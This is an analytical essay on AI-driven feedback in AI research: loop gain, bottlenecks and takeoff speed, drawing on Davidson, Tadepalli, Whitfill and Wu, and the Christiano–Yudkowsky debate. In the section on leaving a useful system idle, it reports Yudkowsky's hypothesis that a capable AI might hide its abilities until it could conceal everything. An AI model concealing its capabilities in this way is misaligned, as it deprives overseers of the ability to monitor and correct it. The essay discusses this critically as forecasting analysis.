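His numerical scenarios measure capability on a scale from 0, today's level, to a limit of 1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broadly human-level AI, is at 0.5, and artificial superintelligence is at 0.8. Progress gets harder towards the limit, while a rising share of AI's potential help gets through testing and integration and reaches the next system. The generation time is half a year. Only the strength of the feedback differs between scenarios. The loop gains below follow from his formula, and the times are in years from 2026.

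| Scenario | Loop gain at the start | Highest loop gain | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.00 | 96.00 |
| Always subcritical | 0.13 | 0.18 | 21.35 | 74.13 |
| Weakly supercritical | 0.75 | 1.06 | 12.90 | 24.73 |
| Transient takeoff | 1.5 | 2.1 | 8.40 | 11.08 |
| Rapid transition | 3.75 | 5.3 | 4.50 | 4.95 |

In the subcritical scenario, feedback brings AGI forward by less than three years and superintelligence by almost twenty-two. The time saved accumulates, and progress is slowest in the final period before superintelligence, so a modest increase in speed saves the most time then. The gain never rises above 0.18, so the scenario provides little information about what happens near the threshold.

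These dates are illustrations rather than forecasts. Burtsev used expert surveys to set 2050 as the year AGI arrives in the scenario without feedback. He chose the feedback strengths and the rate of hardening to produce different patterns, and states that no direct measurements determine their values. The positions of the two capability marks are also illustrative.

Only the weakly supercritical scenario crosses the threshold from below. By his equations, it crosses after a little under three years, when progress is slightly slower than in 2026. Progress never regains its starting speed, even while the loop is supercritical. This is weaker support for a quiet crossing than it seems, because it follows largely from holding the outside contribution to research constant, as all five scenarios do. Under that assumption, progress in a subcritical loop must slow down, so the threshold falls near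 the point where progress is slowest. If outside inputs tripled every year, as in the earlier example, progress would already be speeding up at a loop gain of 0.75.

### How sharp the acceleration can get

Above the threshold, the generation time τ limits how fast a lead can grow. Even if research between one model and the next were instantaneous, each trip round the loop would take τ years and multiply the lead by the loop gain *r*, so the growth rate could not exceed ln(*r*)/τ. With a generation time of half a year, the limit is 19% a year at a loop gain of 1.1. At a gain of two, the lead could double every six months at the fastest.

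The same limit prevents the explosion in the worked example. Without a delay, progress at a loop gain of 1.1 becomes infinitely fast after 4.4 years. With a fixed delay of half a year, growth is still super-exponential but never becomes infinitely fast, and in the long run the rate of progress doubles about every 3.6 years.

Ord proves in general that capability can become infinite by a certain date only if the loop completes infinitely many trips before then. If every trip takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit, and each adds a finite amount, so larger gains per trip cannot make up for the limit. The trips must keep getting shorter, quickly enough that their total length is finite. Ord illustrates this with a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which AI researchers run on the computers they improve. Each doubling of computer speed halves the time to the next,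 so doublings that take two years, one year, six months and so on all fit within four years.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink towards zero in practice. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades, and improving the main training process takes months. An agent can revise the software tools around a model in seconds, but those tools are a small part of what makes a model good at research, and he expects revising them to soon stop yielding improvements if the model itself stays the same. He finds it plausible that automation will shorten the generation time for a while, speeding up growth, until the generation time reaches a minimum. If each generation still improves AI by the same percentage, growth would then settle at a much faster exponential rate, and later level off as AI approaches its limits.

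Training is the most obvious candidate for such a floor. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note labelled as rough, gives a central estimate that once AI has automated research, the efficiency of AI software would have to double five times for the pace of improvement to double. Retraining raises that to six, because the laboratory must use one doubling to make training twice as fast, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In an aggressive scenario where one doubling would have been enough, retraining raises the requirement to two. The proportional delay is therefore largest when acceleration would otherwise have been fastest.

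That estimate assumes laboratories shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. If full automation arrives suddenly, with runs still lasting 100 days, the delay is much longer. In one version of Forethought's spreadsheet model, capability becomes infinite after five months without retraining and after sixteen with it. Starting with 30-day runs reduces the sixteen months to ten. Capability becomes infinite with retraining only because training times in the model can keep falling, which is the assumption that Ord doubts.

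Adding more AI researchers cannot eliminate every delay. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that a field can use only so much research effort at once. He points out that some computations in experiments and training runs must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at the same time but don't shorten the sequence of steps in each. Researchers also have to learn from one another's results.

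Jones's equation has no such limit, since doubling research effort always multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ. If the limit binds, extra researchers add almost nothing and the effective value of λ falls towards zero. That lowers the loop gain and slows the approach to whatever multiplier remains. Whether this happens depends on how fast the means of dividing up research improve. Trammell expects AI agents to be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records directly, but this may be a large one-time gain. He proposes measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed research problem and seeing when additional agents stop helping.

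Progress with a finite top speed could still be dangerously fast. Ord gives the example of feedback that makes AI research ten times faster and then stops accelerating it. Each year would bring as much progress as a decade of research at the human pace.

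## How automating part of the research sets the loop gain

The loop gain is *s*λ/β, where *s* is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI gets 1% better. The examples so far assumed a value for *s*. In a real laboratory, *s* depends on which parts of the research AI can do and how much the remaining parts slow the whole project.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that the gain from speeding up one part of a computation is limited by that part's share of the running time. If a share *f* of the work no longer takes any time, the rest still takes 1 - *f* of the original time, so the whole job runs at most 1/(1 - *f*) times as fast. The limit is 2 times at 50%, 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%.

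Laboratories run into the same limit. At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code.

Amdahl's expression measures uplift, though it has the same form as the feedback multiplier, 1/(1 - *r*), and 0.9 gives ten in both. A laboratory where AI does 90% of the work instantly has an uplift of ten, but its loop gain may still be close to zero. Suppose AI does 90% of the work, measured by the time people would need for it, people do the rest, and a 1% improvement in AI makes it 1% faster at its part. With the running example's return to research (λ/β = 0.75), the loop gain then falls as the uplift rises.

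| AI's speed at its part, relative to people | Uplift | *s* | Loop gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| 10 times | 5.3 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| 100 times | 9.2 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Once AI is 100 times as fast as people, human work takes up 92% of the remaining time, and better AI doesn't shorten that work.

Anthropic overlooks this when it argues that progress would show "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never acquired good research taste. People would spend most of their time choosing directions, which the company puts at a single-digit percentage of the work, while Claude did the rest. If choosing directions stayed at 5% of the work, Amdahl's law would cap the uplift at 20. That would still be enormous, but the compounding would fade as the uplift approached that cap.

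The loop gain falls unless the human part of the work keeps shrinking. Going from 90% to 91% automation removes a tenth of what people still do and raises the limit from 10 to 11.1, while going from 50% to 51% raises it only from 2 to 2.04. If every 1% improvement in AI removes μ% of the remaining human work, the limit rises by μ% each time, whether it is 2 or 100. *s* then equals μ once AI's own part takes almost no time.

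Published figures on automation do not give *f* directly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces an index of how much of the company's research AI performs, on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude was at least a collaborator on over 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

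If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and nothing else changed, research would go 1.35 times as fast. But people still supervise that work, and collaboration with Claude saves time too. If the work Claude leads took a tenth of its former time and the collaborative work took half, research would go about 2.2 times as fast. Those two fractions are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. The index also weights each kind of work by the staff time spent on it, as Tadepalli notes. A task that AI took over completely would use no staff time, so it would drop out of the index unless the weights came from an earlier date.

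### Tasks that complement one another

Researchers can often make up for a shortage of one thing with more of another, for example by testing more ideas when they are poor at choosing between them. Amdahl's law doesn't allow for this, because it treats every bottleneck as absolute. Tadepalli's model lets the strictness of the bottlenecks vary.

Tadepalli first objects that Jones's equation treats research effort as a single quantity, so that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same reasoning applies to millions of copies of a mediocre model.

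His alternative divides research into a continuous range of tasks. AI's capability, α, is the share of tasks it can do, and its efficiency is its output on those tasks per unit of computing power. Efficiency times the available computing power gives *X*, the supply of AI labour in researcher-equivalents. The laboratory also has *L* human researchers, who can do any task. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution, σ, between zero and one. At σ = 0, extra output on one task cannot make up for any shortage on another, and it makes up for more as σ approaches one.

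If the laboratory divides its people and computing power as well as possible, and people do only the tasks that AI can't, its research capacity is

*R* = [α^(1/σ) × *X*^((σ - 1)/σ) + (1 - α)^(1/σ) × *L*^((σ - 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ - 1))

Now let AI labour become unlimited. The exponent on *X* is negative, so the first term vanishes, and what remains simplifies to a ceiling:

*R* = *L*(1 - α)^(-1/(1 - σ))

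At σ = 0 the ceiling is *L*/(1 - α), which is Amdahl's law. Researchers move from the automated tasks to the rest, so when half the tasks are automated, each remaining task gets twice as many researchers. When σ is above zero, abundant AI output also makes up for part of what is still scarce, and the ceiling rises steeply.

| σ | Ceiling when AI can do 50% | Ceiling when AI can do 90% |
|---|---|---|
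| 0 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.61 | 6 times | 370 times |
| 0.83 | 59 times | 760,000 times |

Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61, a value from Epoch AI's economic model of automation, and treats everything from 0 to 0.83 as possible. Within that range, two laboratories that automate the same 90% of their tasks could face ceilings that differ by a factor of tens of thousands. Nobody has estimated σ for AI research. The values in use come from studies of how whole economies substitute machinery for labour, which is weak evidence about a laboratory.

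Reaching the ceiling of 370 also takes a great deal of AI labour. With σ at 0.61 and 90% of tasks automated, research capacity is multiplied by 68 with 100 researcher-equivalents of AI per human, by about 207 with 1,000, and by 315 with 10,000.

### Why capability and efficiency must both improve

Better AI raises research capacity by increasing efficiency and by reducing the share of tasks that only humans can do. If a 1% improvement in technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the human-only share by μ%, *s* is roughly a weighted average of η and μ/(1 - σ), with most of the weight on whichever kind of labour is holding research back. (A correction for spreading the same computing power over more tasks disappears as automation nears completion.) In the example with 90% automation, the weight on efficiency is 0.66 with 100 researcher-equivalents of AI per human, 0.31 with 1,000 and 0.09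 with 10,000.

In the long run all the weight goes to the smaller of the two terms, so progress can sustain its own acceleration only if both of these are above one:

efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1 - σ)β)

If efficiency improves quickly but capability hardly improves, AI labour becomes plentiful for the tasks it can do, and the speed of research approaches the ceiling set by the tasks that still need humans. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol's observation that the sectors where productivity grows slowest take up a rising share of costs.

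The opposite, less familiar failure occurs when capability improves quickly while efficiency stands still. AI can do more kinds of work, but the computing power that runs it is fixed, so the same supply of AI labour spreads over more tasks. Research capacity can never exceed *L* + *X*, the total of human and AI labour. If a laboratory has AI labour equal to its human staff, even an AI that could do every task would only double its capacity. The laboratory reaches that doubling once AI can do half the tasks, and further capability adds nothing until efficiency improves. Tadepalli compares efficiency to population growth because it increases the number of AI researchers.

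In the running example, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.8, passing the threshold requires η above 1.33 and, if σ is 0.61, μ above 0.52. That means each doubling of the technology would have to make AI at least 2.5 times as productive per unit of computing power and remove at least 30% of the tasks that only people can do, or at least 60% with strict bottlenecks. Tadepalli's calibration suggests that the efficiency gain is more likely to fall short than the reduction in human-only tasks.

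He holds human staff and computing power fixed. If both grow from outside and both returns are below one, his equations imply that progress settles at the slower of two rates:

(λ/β) × growth of staff / (1 - capability returns)

(λ/β) × growth of computing power for AI researchers / (1 - efficiency returns)

The feedback multiplier keeps its usual form, but it multiplies the growth of whichever input is scarce. When human tasks are the bottleneck, buying chips faster does not change the long-run rate of progress.

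The weight on AI labour can in principle be measured from a laboratory's spending. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a laboratory allocates its budget to minimise costs, 1% more AI labour raises research effort by 1% times AI labour's share of research spending. Doubling the growth of AI labour therefore helps far less if running AI researchers takes 10% of the budget than if it takes 60%. No laboratory has published this share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months, but the starting level is unknown.

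In Tadepalli's model, quantity can still replace quality within a single task, but experience with agents gives some reason to doubt this. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, then roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while the returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly. If agents run out of improvements they can find, making them cheaper adds little. The agents' curve came from one run on one problem, and models have improved since, so the result is a reason for caution about the efficiency channel but not a reliable measure of its strength.

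### When experiments are scarce

Tadepalli's computing power runs AI researchers. His model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which may be the tighter constraint.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examine this by supposing that AI can already replace human researchers completely. Research then needs labour, which grows as AI improves, and computing power for experiments, which stays fixed. What happens depends on the elasticity of substitution between them:

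- Above one, labour can stand in for experiments, and the loop gain approaches λ/β, as if experiments were no constraint.
- At exactly one, the loop gain is λ/β times labour's share in research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went on researchers' salaries. With a return to research of 0.75, a share of a third gives a loop gain of 0.25.
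- Below one, experiments become an absolute limit and the loop gain falls to zero. Progress could then accelerate only if ideas were getting easier to find, in which case a fixed human staff could cause an explosion without any AI.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from 27 firm-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They measured how the ratio of research computing power to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing. Their first specification counts raw computing power and gives an elasticity of 2.58, so the two are good substitutes. The second counts how many experiments a laboratory can run at nearly the scale of its largest models and gives -0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

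The results differ because computation became much cheaper relative to a researcher's time, while the largest models grew so much that a full-scale experiment became more expensive. In the second specification, better algorithms do not change the number of full-scale experiments, because they raise the effective amount of research computing and the effective size of the frontier model by the same factor.

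Neither estimate is reliable. When Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing differently, the first elasticity drops from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 falls below the dividing line, where a bottleneck eventually stops the loop. They also had no yearly figures for research computing, so they set it at a third of training computing for every firm in every year. This assumption makes the number of full-scale experiments constant, and they concede that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The fraction is also doubtful, because Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

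There is good reason to distrust the first specification more, because its estimate falls sharply once the size of training runs is taken into account. If raw computing power were the right measure, the estimate should not change. This suggests that scale matters, but it doesn't show that full-scale experiments are indispensable.

AI might also reduce the need for large experiments. Researchers who can predict a large model's behaviour from experiments a thousandth of its size can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. If AI researchers are only as good at this as people are, the conditions above do not change. If they are better by some fixed amount, the laboratory gets a one-time gain, and only continuing improvement would keep the limit on experiments from holding back research.

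### Growth spurts and narrow acceleration

A loop gain above one may not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help much more with some parts of model training than with others, and show how this could produce "growth spurts". Suppose training uses two algorithms that initially need equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only the second. Making the second algorithm ten times as efficient cuts the total compute by 45%, which makes training 1.8 times as efficient. But a further 1% improvement in the second algorithm then raises overall efficiency by only 0.09%, down from 0.5% at the start, and the loop is correspondingly weaker. The loop gain could start above one and fall well below it, stalling the spurt, unless AI learned to improve the first algorithm too.

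Some algorithms also have natural limits. If the low-level code running on the chips uses 50% of their capacity, perfect code could only double efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster. They expect it to help less with new model architectures, which take many resources to test. A laboratory could therefore see a real burst of acceleration but learn little from it about the parts of research that matter next.

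Only narrow capabilities, those that help with AI research, enter the loop gain. Broad capabilities benefit from better algorithms but don't feed back into the research. Algorithms accelerate only if the total elasticity exceeds one. For broad capabilities to accelerate as well, according to Cunningham and colleagues, the sum of the total elasticity and the percentage change in the pass-through from algorithms to broad capabilities for each 1% gain in efficiency must also exceed one. If the total elasticity is 1.1 and the pass-through falls by 0.2% for each 1% gain, the sum is 0.9, so algorithms accelerate without limit while the growth of broad capabilities slows down.

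The pass-through could fall because work outside AI laboratories needs data that the laboratories lack. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports that participants disagreed on this point at a July 2025 workshop on automated AI research held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Some thought it self-evident that an AI capable of AI research would succeed at many other tasks. Others expected each new field to require expensive data collection, or slow trial and error in the physical world. The pass-through depends heavily on how much data a model needs to learn an unfamiliar task. If automated research reduced that amount, narrow progress would soon spread to many other fields.

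### A gradual rise or a jump

In Tadepalli's model, the loop gain never makes a final jump because people always have some tasks left. He assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length, measured by the time an expert needs, and that research task lengths have a long tail. Each doubling of the length AI can manage then automates the same fraction of the remaining human work.

Early in the process, while there is too little AI labour to fill all the kinds of work AI can do, *s* equals η times AI's share of total research labour. That share is 9% when there is one researcher-equivalent of AI for every ten people, 50% when the numbers are equal and 90% when AI outnumbers people nine to one. The loop gain therefore rises with the uplift, whereas under strict bottlenecks with a fixed human part it fell as the uplift rose. With η at one and an uplift of about nine, *s* is 0.89 here and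 0.08 under strict bottlenecks.

The loop gain jumps only if a block of tasks resists automation for a long time and is then automated all at once. If the human part shrinks smoothly, the gain changes smoothly, even with strict bottlenecks (σ = 0). Suppose AI does 95% of the work almost instantly, people do the other 5% for years, and then a new model can do that too. Before the new model, uplift is close to 20 and the loop gain is near zero. Afterwards, research effort grows in proportion to AI labour, and the loop gain jumps to λ/β. In the running example λ/β is 0.75, so the gain stays below the threshold, but if it were 1.2, the loop would go from almost no feedback to supercritical without passing through the values between.

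Research taste is the obvious candidate for such a block. Anthropic suggests it may be one more ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires. The company took 129 moments when its researchers had gone down a wrong path and asked models for a better next step. A Claude judge preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Where the human's move had been strong, models did better only about 20% of the time. This looks more like gradual improvement than an all-or-nothing ability, though choosing a next step is much easier than choosing a research programme.

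Toner and colleagues rank research tasks from engineering, through running experiments and having ideas, up to setting strategy. They warn that there may be little evidence of progress on the highest-level tasks until shortly before full automation, and suggest tracking how long AI takes to move from each level to the next. They also describe an "expanding pie", in which people keep discovering new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. The human share of the work would then stop shrinking even as AI took over existing tasks, so the final jump would never come.

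A shortage of computing power for experiments would also limit a jump in the loop gain. If computing power and labour are strong complements, automating the last human task moves the bottleneck from labour to computing power. Research speeds up until the AI researchers are using the available experiments as well as they can, and then the loop gain falls back towards zero.

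## The argument that acceleration must be visible before the threshold

A sudden jump in the loop gain would give little warning. People who expect a slow takeoff think such a jump is unlikely, because AI that can do part of a job usually arrives before AI that can do all of it. Christiano, in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), made this argument about AI in general, and in 2022 he applied it to AI research in an exchange with Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares. Christiano doesn't use the term loop gain, but in those terms the argument goes roughly as follows:

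1. Before anyone can build AI that is very good at improving AI, someone can build AI that is somewhat worse at it.
2. Laboratories will use the worse system, because it pays.
3. The loop gain therefore passes through intermediate values on its way to one.
4. At those values, feedback already multiplies the rate of progress.
5. The passage takes long enough, and happens openly enough, for people to notice.

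Christiano, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, says that AI that slightly accelerates AI development will come first, then AI that does so significantly, and then AI that "radically accelerates AI development."

### Slightly worse designs and much worse results

Christiano starts from the claim that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to work out than the thing itself, so if many people are trying, someone will get the worse version running first. Yudkowsky mostly accepts this in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a commentary on the essay followed by a long online chat between the two. But he denies that a design with 95% of the ideas must have even 10% of the effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, the pile was almost critical but far less useful than a critical one. Chimpanzees have most of the machinery of the human brain but have made no progress toward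 reaching the Moon.

Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or designing technology, so a small change could bring a huge gain in abilities that evolution had not been improving. AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so they should already have found the easy gains. He similarly attributes the jump in performance with AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion Go player in 2016, to a large laboratory taking over a problem that individual programmers had been working on.

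Yudkowsky answers that even in a crowded field, some approaches get little attention. The Wright brothers built their aircraft while almost everyone else who spent money on transport spent it on something else. Investors could likewise put a trillion dollars into AI, and a small group outside the mainstream could still build the decisive prototype.

After this exchange, Christiano's claim is that progress is smooth where many well-funded groups are already trying to improve an ability. For AI that does AI research, that condition holds much better in 2026 than it did in 2021. Coding agents are a major product, and the laboratories use them on their own research. At OpenAI, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that they finish rose from 23% to 46% in seven months, rather than jumping from none to all. That is good evidence about the present kind of AI, but little evidence about a new kind that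 somebody might discover. Tom Davidson, in his report for Open Philanthropy, finds the specific arguments for a jump unconvincing but still gives about a 6% chance of a jump equal to more than ten years of progress around the human level.

### Reasons to leave a useful system idle

Christiano argues that people would have a commercial incentive to use AI before it could take over the world. He reasons that if someone can raise enough money to train an AI capable of takeover, then six months earlier someone could have spent half as much to train one that could transform the world, and made enormous profits in those six months.

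Yudkowsky thinks regulation would block most of those profits. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day is worth little if approval takes years. He expects world output to stay on its old trend until the end. He adds that a capable AI might hide its abilities, because a system that could conceal 95% of what it was doing would have reason to wait until it could conceal everything.

The point about regulation is much stronger for the wider economy than for AI research. A laboratory generally needs nobody's approval to let an agent edit its own training code, and it has no customers to reassure. This is why Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, expects the use of AI in AI research to follow its capabilities fairly closely. Concealment is harder to rule out, but it would have to begin before the AI's help with research became obvious. Weaker models that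 could not plan it would already have been helping.

Christiano accepts one large exception. He told Yudkowsky that a fast takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to the AI's abilities, and then suddenly changed their minds. The end of a long moratorium could have this effect if it came suddenly. The more AI improved during the moratorium, the more the loop gain would jump when it ended.

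### When people leave the loop

The loop gain can jump even if AI improves smoothly and laboratories use it at once, for example if people do the last 5% of the work for years and a new model then takes over all of it. Christiano expects that by the time people drop out of a process, they will be making only modest improvements to its output, so removing them will not release a sharp bottleneck. As Astral Codex Ten puts it, a breakthrough will need a thousandth of an hour of human labour before it needs none, and going from there to zero makes little difference.

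That is right if the human part keeps shrinking, but Christiano gives no reason why it must. Suppose it does get stuck at 5%. If AI does the other 95% in almost no time, research effort still rises nearly twentyfold. With λ at 0.6, progress would become about six times as fast if this help arrived all at once, then slow over a long period as the laboratory used up the easier discoveries. The acceleration would be visible before the threshold, but it would be misleading, because an observer who saw the slowdown might well conclude that the gains from automation were over just before the last bottleneck disappeared.

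### How long the passage takes

The longer the gain takes to climb to one, the more of the multiplier appears before the crossing. At the crossing, progress is 1.3 times as fast after a one-year climb from 0.3, and 2.9 times as fast after a five-year climb. The slow-takeoff argument therefore depends on a slow climb, which continuity does not guarantee. A gain that changes smoothly must pass through every value between 0.3 and one, but it could do so within a month. Yudkowsky makes this complaint about the essay, in which he thinks "before" implicitly means five years before when it could mean five days.

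Christiano supports this step, the weakest in the argument, with an estimate of speed. In his chat with Yudkowsky he predicts that in any given field AI's output will gradually catch up with people's. He expects AI to then take about a year, not weeks, to become twice as useful. He questions why AI would overtake human researchers only once it could double its capability in ten seconds. Human culture overtook biological evolution when the two were changing things at about the same speed, long before culture reached its present speed. In the same way, AI should take over most of the work of improving AI while the pace is still close to the human one.

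The argument is plausible, but a year is not long. Christiano also imagines AI doubling the speed of the whole field of AI research, then doubling it again six months later, and again three months after that. If the pattern continued, all later doublings would happen within a year of the first. He offers this only as a possibility, but it means that even on a slow-takeoff view, most of the warning may have to come before AI has doubled the pace of research.

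People also have to be looking at the right measure to see acceleration. Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper about a benchmark. In the year it goes from about 66 to 200, society is transformed, although the underlying rate of progress has not changed. Christiano responds to examples like this by inviting critics to name the measure they care about, such as jobs or revenue, and offering to predict gradual change in that too. The challenge is fair, but it can't be settled for abilities that nobody has thought to measure. The pace of research is easier to track, at least for people inside the laboratories.

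(Yudkowsky doubts, too, that people would respond sensibly to what they saw, and gives the handling of Covid as his example. He may be right, but an acceleration that governments ignore is still visible.)

### Past the threshold and still slow

Christiano's argument does not require the acceleration to come before the threshold. In his 2022 exchange with Soares, he argued that "k > 1" is not a key threshold. Yudkowsky uses *k* for the number of further improvements that one improvement enables an AI system to find and make, so a *k* above one corresponds to a loop gain above one.

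On the view Christiano rejects, an early AI improves some parts of its own design, makes rapid progress and then runs out of things it can improve. A later innovation lets it improve enough of the parts to keep improving by itself. Progress is then extremely fast by human standards, but until that point people do most of the research and the world looks much as it does today.

Christiano thinks this puts too much weight on what the AI can do alone. People and AI together form the system that improves AI, and he expects this combined system to have increasing returns well before takeoff. A loop is supercritical if each improvement leads to more than one other, whether that takes a week or a century. The human population was in a supercritical loop for most of the last two thousand years, and one of its doublings took 1,100 years. In the 2018 essay, he describes AI as another, faster step in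 hyperbolic growth that is already under way.

On this account, the quantity to watch is how long AI takes to improve by a given amount. He told Yudkowsky that if some system could run away in a day, then years earlier there was a system that could have done it in a month, and the earlier system would have taken off first. One can therefore estimate the speed of takeoff from the present rate of progress and how quickly that rate is likely to rise.

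Subcritical amplification is a separate reason to expect visible acceleration. It speeds up progress before the crossing, because a loop with a gain of 0.8 already has a multiplier of five. In Christiano's version, the crossing may go unnoticed, and the acceleration becomes obvious afterwards, during the years when a supercritical system is still slow. If a laboratory measured its loop gain and got 1.1, someone relying on subcritical amplification would conclude that most of the warning was over. Christiano could reply that there might be years of it to come. In the earlier example with a gain of 1.1 and a half-year generation time, the rate of progress takes about 3.6 years to double in the long run.

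His version fails if the system becomes fast soon after it becomes supercritical. That could happen if the gain jumped from below one to well above it, or if AI agents cut the generation time from months to days. Soares's answer did not depend on self-improvement. He expected AI to cross some other threshold, like the one humans crossed and chimpanzees did not.

### Davidson's model of the approach

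Davidson's 2023 report was the first detailed attempt to quantify the argument. It defines takeoff as the period between AI being able to take over 20% of cognitive work and being able to take over all of it. AI counts as able to take over a task if organisations could profitably hand it over within a year by making that a priority, and if there is enough computing power to run all the copies required. AI at the 20% mark could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

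Davidson first estimates how much more effective compute it takes to train the second kind of AI than the first. His best guess is 10,000 times as much, though he considers anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. He bases this on weak evidence, such as how much language models improved with scale and how intelligence varies with brain size. The model then simulates how quickly effective compute grows as companies spend more, chips improve and algorithms get better. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more tasks, including some in chip and algorithm research, which speeds up the growth.

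Some tasks still limit progress on the others. If AI automated half the tasks in a field of research overnight and only matched people on them, output would double. With unlimited AI labour, it would rise eightfold.

| Version of the model | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Rising human investment, no help from AI | about 12 years |
| The same, with AI automating research and other work | about 5 years |
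| Median of 10,000 runs with varied assumptions | 2.9 years |

Early automation therefore makes takeoff about 2.5 times as fast on average. A settled loop with a gain of 0.6 would have the same effect, but in the model AI's contribution starts small and becomes very large. The median run is shorter than five years partly because Davidson discarded combinations of assumptions under which AI could already have automated a noticeable share of work in 2023. This removed many of the cases with the widest gap between partial and full automation. A tenth of the runs take less than 0.8 years, and a tenth take more than 12.5.

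For the question of warning, the path matters more than the total. These are the median doubling times, in years, at various points before full automation:

| Years before full automation | Algorithms | Chip performance per dollar | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 21.1 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Five years before full automation, algorithms improve only about 1.2 times as fast as they did five years earlier, which people could easily put down to larger budgets. Two years before, they improve 2.4 times as fast, and one year before, more than ten times. World output gives a much earlier signal, since a doubling time of 8.4 years means growth of 8 to 9% a year. But Davidson warns that these growth rates are probably too high, because the model has no delay between developing AI and deploying it. World output is therefore the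 least trustworthy warning in the table as well as the clearest early one, and without it there may be only two or three years of unmistakable acceleration.

Davidson agrees with Christiano that takeoff will probably be continuous, but doesn't think this makes it slow. Even with no discontinuity, Davidson gives about a 15% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year and about 60% that it lasts less than five. Astral Codex Ten compares this to Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. If AI remains under human control, Davidson expects its use to spread more slowly than its capabilities grow, taking about ten years to go from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%.

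The model also supports Christiano's claim that a slow takeoff brings large effects sooner. If the difficulty of full automation is held fixed, shortening takeoff by two years delays full automation by three years, because earlier, less capable AI has had less time to help.

Davidson assumes that capabilities rise smoothly with effective compute and that researchers use new AI without delay. His results therefore show how fast takeoff could be if the first steps of Christiano's argument are correct, but they don't test whether takeoff will be continuous.

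His figures do show how a system could be supercritical and still slow. He estimates from past data that each doubling of cumulative research spending brings about 1.25 doublings in the efficiency of algorithms and about five in chip performance per dollar. If AI accounts for a share *s* of the research effort in both fields, the two loops have gains of about 1.25*s* and 5*s*, ignoring the equipment and experiments that research also needs. These gains add up to one when *s* is 16%, so by this rough calculation the combined system would cross the threshold while people still did about 84% of the research. Yet most of the combined gain comes from chips, which respond slowly. If annual spending on chip research began to grow at 17% a year instead of 5%, it would take about eight years for cumulative spending to grow faster than 10% a year.

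### What later models changed

In Davidson's model, AI improves along a single scale, effective compute. As effective compute grows, AI can do more kinds of task, and the better algorithms that help raise it also supply more AI labour. In Tadepalli's model, the range of tasks and the amount of labour can improve separately, so steady progress in one is not a sign that the whole loop is getting stronger.

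Later work also re-examined the bottlenecks in Davidson's model. Davidson had to guess how much a shortage of computing power for experiments would slow research on algorithms. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this and got two conflicting estimates, one implying that the shortage hardly matters and the other that it stops the feedback loop. Davidson also reduced the benefit of each additional researcher by a fixed penalty, whereas Trammell argues that beyond some point more researchers may add almost nothing. When Astral Codex Ten tried different settings in the model, severe versions of either limit were among the few changes that removed the explosive growth.

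In later papers with other economists and philosophers, Davidson focuses more on whether the loop gain exceeds one after AI has automated research. This question is more precise than how many years takeoff will last, but answering it tells us less about what people would see before that point. If only narrow capabilities accelerate, as Cunningham and colleagues think possible, the early rise in world output that Davidson's model predicts may never come, and outsiders would lose their best warning.

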